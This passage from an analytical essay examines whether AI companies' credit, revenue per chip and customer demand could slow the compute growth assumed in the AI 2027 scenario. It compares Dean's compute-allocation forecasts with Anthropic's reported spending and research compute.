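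Oracle's shares had fallen 7.8% that day, after the news that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal. Disappointing sales at OpenAI had quickly hurt investors in a company that rents it datacenters, so the revenue and capital objections are harder to separate than they first appear. Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, suggested in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI.

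### Lending beyond 2027

Investors have already committed much of the money for 2027. Anthropic's lenders, for instance, expect to have paid out about $24 billion for TPUs by summer 2027. A credit squeeze that began now would therefore mainly affect the buildout in 2028 and after.

That would matter little if AI 2027's dates were right, but its authors now expect the takeoff to come later. They measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events of December 2027 would happen around May 2029. The companies would need at least one more large round of borrowing, and would have to arrange it before they had the AI whose revenue was supposed to repay it.

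Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would rise from 0.9% of global GDP in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, but only to 1.4% in 2028. If the world economy grows 5% a year in dollar terms, AI investment would rise by about half in 2027 and by 13% in 2028. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, companies would still add about 1.6 times as much compute in 2028 as in 2027. In Dean's forecast, chip production grows 2.4-fold in 2027. Goldman's figures look like Lifland's gradual slowdown, not an AI winter, but Goldman extrapolated them from current estimates, a method that would not predict a crash.

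Even without a crash, ordinary economic growth can't sustain the recent pace of compute growth. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total AI spending to more than double annually. Spending could grow that fast from $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

A recession is the most likely cause of Randaly's cliff, and AI spending now supports the economy that lenders depend on. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School. DAL imagined a downturn that began elsewhere and forced AI companies to economize. A downturn could also begin with lenders cutting back on datacenters. The economy would then weaken, AI companies' customers would spend less, and lenders would have more reason to cut back. Randaly thought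 governments might then take over the funding, which could let growth continue to 2030 or beyond.

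## Whether serving customers takes compute away from research

Even if AI companies earn everything Dean projected and lenders supply the rest, research could go more slowly than in AI 2027 because paying customers are using the chips.

The claim that serving customers takes compute away from research conflicts with the revenue objection. Weak sales leave a company short of money but with chips to spare for research, while strong sales bring in money but leave fewer chips for research. A company can face both problems only if it earns so little per chip that it has to use most of its chips to serve customers and still struggles to pay for them.

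DAL, a critic of AI 2027, made a similar argument, but expected investor pressure rather than a shortage of chips to draw companies away from research. Randaly also thought that serving customers would hold research back, but by using up revenue, not chips.

### How Dean divides the chips

Dean splits the leading company's compute into six uses. These include external deployment, which means running models for customers, and research automation, which means running the AI models that do the company's own research. Dean counts the experiments those models design as a separate use.

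| | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 4M | 7M | 15M |
| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Monitoring AI outputs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The customers' share falls mainly because Dean expected the company to delay releasing its best models in 2027, when they would be more useful for speeding up its own research. The share for experiments grows because AI researchers would have more ideas than the company could test. Research automation stays at 6% for the same reason, since running more AI researchers would take chips that the existing ones could use for experiments.

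In Dean's forecast, the share of compute serving customers falls, but the fleet grows so much that this compute still increases about 27-fold, from 75,000 H100e in 2024 to about 2 million in 2027. Revenue grows 35-fold over the same period.

The starting figure of 75,000 chips is a rough estimate. Dean checked it against a February 2024 tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company generated 100 billion words a day. Dean guessed how much that had grown over the year, added the text users typed in, and found that 75,000 chips could plausibly handle the total.

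### What each chip has to earn

Dean doesn't give the revenue per customer-serving chip, but his tables contain the figures needed to calculate it. The calculation below, which is not his, multiplies the leading company's average compute by the share used to serve customers, then divides revenue by the result.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute serving customers (H100e) | 83,000 | 300,000 | 1.1M | 1.8M |
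| Revenue | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Revenue per H100e serving customers | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |

The forecast depends on each chip earning almost twice as much in 2027, when revenue triples but the compute serving customers grows by only about 60%. In the two years before that, revenue per chip declines gradually.

Dean's quarterly figures for 2027 add up to $120 billion in compute costs for an average of 10.75 million H100e, or about $11,000 each. If a chip serving customers earns $78,000, about 14% of the chips have to serve customers to cover the compute bill, or 12% if the bill is the $100 billion in Dean's annual table. He has about 17% of the chips serving customers over the year.

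If each chip earned half as much, roughly the 2026 level, the company would need about 29% of its chips to serve customers. It would have to move about 1.3 million H100e from research to customer service, and customers would have to want the extra service. Research would still have about 7.3 million H100e, compared with 2.8 million in 2026.

These shares leave out salaries, other running costs and the up-front capital for any datacenters the company builds itself. Another $20 billion a year of expenses would raise the shares to 17% and 34%.

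### Whether competition would let earnings per chip double

A chip's earnings depend on how much text it can process and the price customers pay for that text. Better software and smaller models let it process more text. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that a new generation of models typically costs about a third as much to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. But if rivals make the same improvement and cut their prices by two thirds, each chip earns no more than before.

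In Dean's forecast for 2027, a chip serving customers earns about seven times what it costs. Rivals with similar models would have a strong reason to rent more chips and charge customers less. That might not happen if no chips were available, or if the leader's models were much better than its rivals', but no real company has had a lead like OpenBrain's in the scenario.

Withholding the best model is also riskier in a close race. Dean suggested that a company might sell a few institutions early access to sensitive models, such as cyber-defence agents, at high prices. That would raise earnings per chip, but only while nobody else sold a comparable model openly.

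Anthropic's accounts are the best available test, and they support Dean more than this reasoning would suggest. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025 and earned $4.5 billion, or about $1.70 for each dollar of that compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of that compute bill went to serving customers. On that estimate, Anthropic earned more than $5.40 for each dollar of compute it used for customers.

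Dean's figures imply $4.00 to $5.40 for 2026, depending on which of his cost estimates one uses, and about $7 for 2027. Anthropic had already reached or passed his 2026 level while facing close competitors.

The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. When a customer buys Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon or Google, the cloud company's own machines may do the work, and their cost may not appear in Anthropic's compute bill. Epoch AI estimated that including such machines would have raised Anthropic's compute by roughly a quarter in 2025. If they also added a quarter to the 2026 bill, all of it for customers, Anthropic would have earned about $3 per dollar. That is still a large improvement on 2025, but well short of what Dean needs for 2027.

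The improvement may also have stopped. Compute costs rose from 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year to 58% in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Price cuts or a decision to do more research could explain the rise.

### Who went short in 2026

In 2026, demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips, so companies had to choose between customers and research. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Epoch AI attributes the increase mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei said that growth had overwhelmed Anthropic and increased its need for compute to serve customers, according to a news report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. Anthropic agreed to rent a datacenter with about 300,000 H100e and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year,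 more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025.

In the same interview, Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models and will not go below it, even if customers become harder to serve. Podcast Digest infers that this is why Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models. Rao doesn't seem to have said so directly, but the inference is plausible. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that the company used one pool of compute for both developing models and serving customers.

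Anthropic's compute spending also favored research over serving customers. Serving customers accounted for about 40% of the compute spending that Epoch AI could identify at Anthropic in 2025, and less than a third in the first half of 2026. Most of the spending in those six months went to research and development, and Anthropic spent more on research compute than the $4.1 billion it had spent in all of 2025. Dean's best guess was that the customers' share would fall from 30% to 28% between the two years. That was fairly accurate, at least for Anthropic, the company whose sales grew fastest.

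Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep favouring research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this would rather turn customers away than stop its experiments.

Researchers and customers also don't always need chips at the same time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Training can then use chips that would otherwise sit idle when customer demand is low, so serving customers takes less compute away from research than the number of chips assigned to customers suggests.

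For a few months, the number of chips is nearly fixed, so every extra customer competes with experiments for compute. Over a year or two, the company can spend the revenue on more chips, so serving customers can increase the compute available for research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on compute for customers earned enough to pay for itself and for more than four dollars of other compute. Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and has been growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

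### Moving chips back to customers

Nesov argued that AI companies size their research compute to match the compute they expect to need for customers a year later. If growth slowed, a company could switch some of its research chips to serving customers within weeks or months and become profitable, if there was enough demand. He thought it would still have a reasonable amount of compute left for training the next year's models.

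This would protect lenders but delay AI 2027's timeline, as would the cuts in research spending that Nesov also suggested. Rao's minimum would limit the delay, but he gave no figure for it.

Whether a company short of money would shift chips from research to serving customers depends on why it was short. If investors had lost confidence but customers still wanted more service, the shift would bring in revenue. If sales had stalled, the extra chips would earn little, and a company tied to long leases might as well use them for research until its cash ran out. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate of spending. But its compute commitments come to roughly $800 billion, so the cash would run out much sooner if spending kept growing.

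Two of AI 2027's authors, Dean and Larsen (2026), propose using this trade-off to slow AI progress. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, companies would move compute out of research that makes models more capable. In an illustrative example, such research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The plan also includes regular public disclosures and outside auditors, which suggests that Dean and Larsen don't expect companies to make such a large shift just because customers are willing to pay.

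### How much compute automated research needs

Training a leading model took much less compute than Dean expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Dean had put the figure for Agent-1, the model that OpenBrain finishes training in February 2026, at 4 × 10^27, at least 40 times as many.

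Kaplan's figure covers all stages of training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it doesn't cover every model. Nesov replied there that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 10,600 H100s a full year at 30% of their peak speed, the rate Dean assumed. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could finish the run in four days if it used all of them. At 10% of peak speed, which may be more accurate for some kinds of training, the run would take twelve days. Serving customers is therefore unlikely to leave a leading company without enough chips to train such a model.

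Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs behind released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, training data, unreleased models and other research. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are better.

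Cheap training runs help AI 2027's case by letting a company build a strong model with less money, but they also hurt it by letting rivals do the same. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked can skip much of the exploration and copy the result for a fraction of the cost. That would make it harder for the leader to keep prices high enough to double its earnings per chip.

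Running AI researchers seems to take about as much compute as Dean estimated. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research used two thirds of Anthropic's total compute, that would be 8% of the total, compared with Dean's estimates of 4% for 2026 and 6% for 2027. Anthropic may define AI-driven research more broadly than he did.

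Research at Anthropic also appears to have sped up during the shortage. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to the company when it studied this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the report that capabilities are probably improving at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

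METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model. The article says a critic replied that this may be true only because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who now feels limited by ideas and compute rather than by writing code.

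The critic used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to the product of research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, halving research compute slows progress by about 27%.

If Dean is wrong about earnings per chip and they stay near their 2026 level, the formula roughly implies that the company would have to move about 15% of its 2027 research compute to customers, which would slow progress by about 7%. The loss would be larger if AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments, as AI 2027 largely assumes. Even if progress slowed by the full 15%, a year's worth of research would take about fourteen months.
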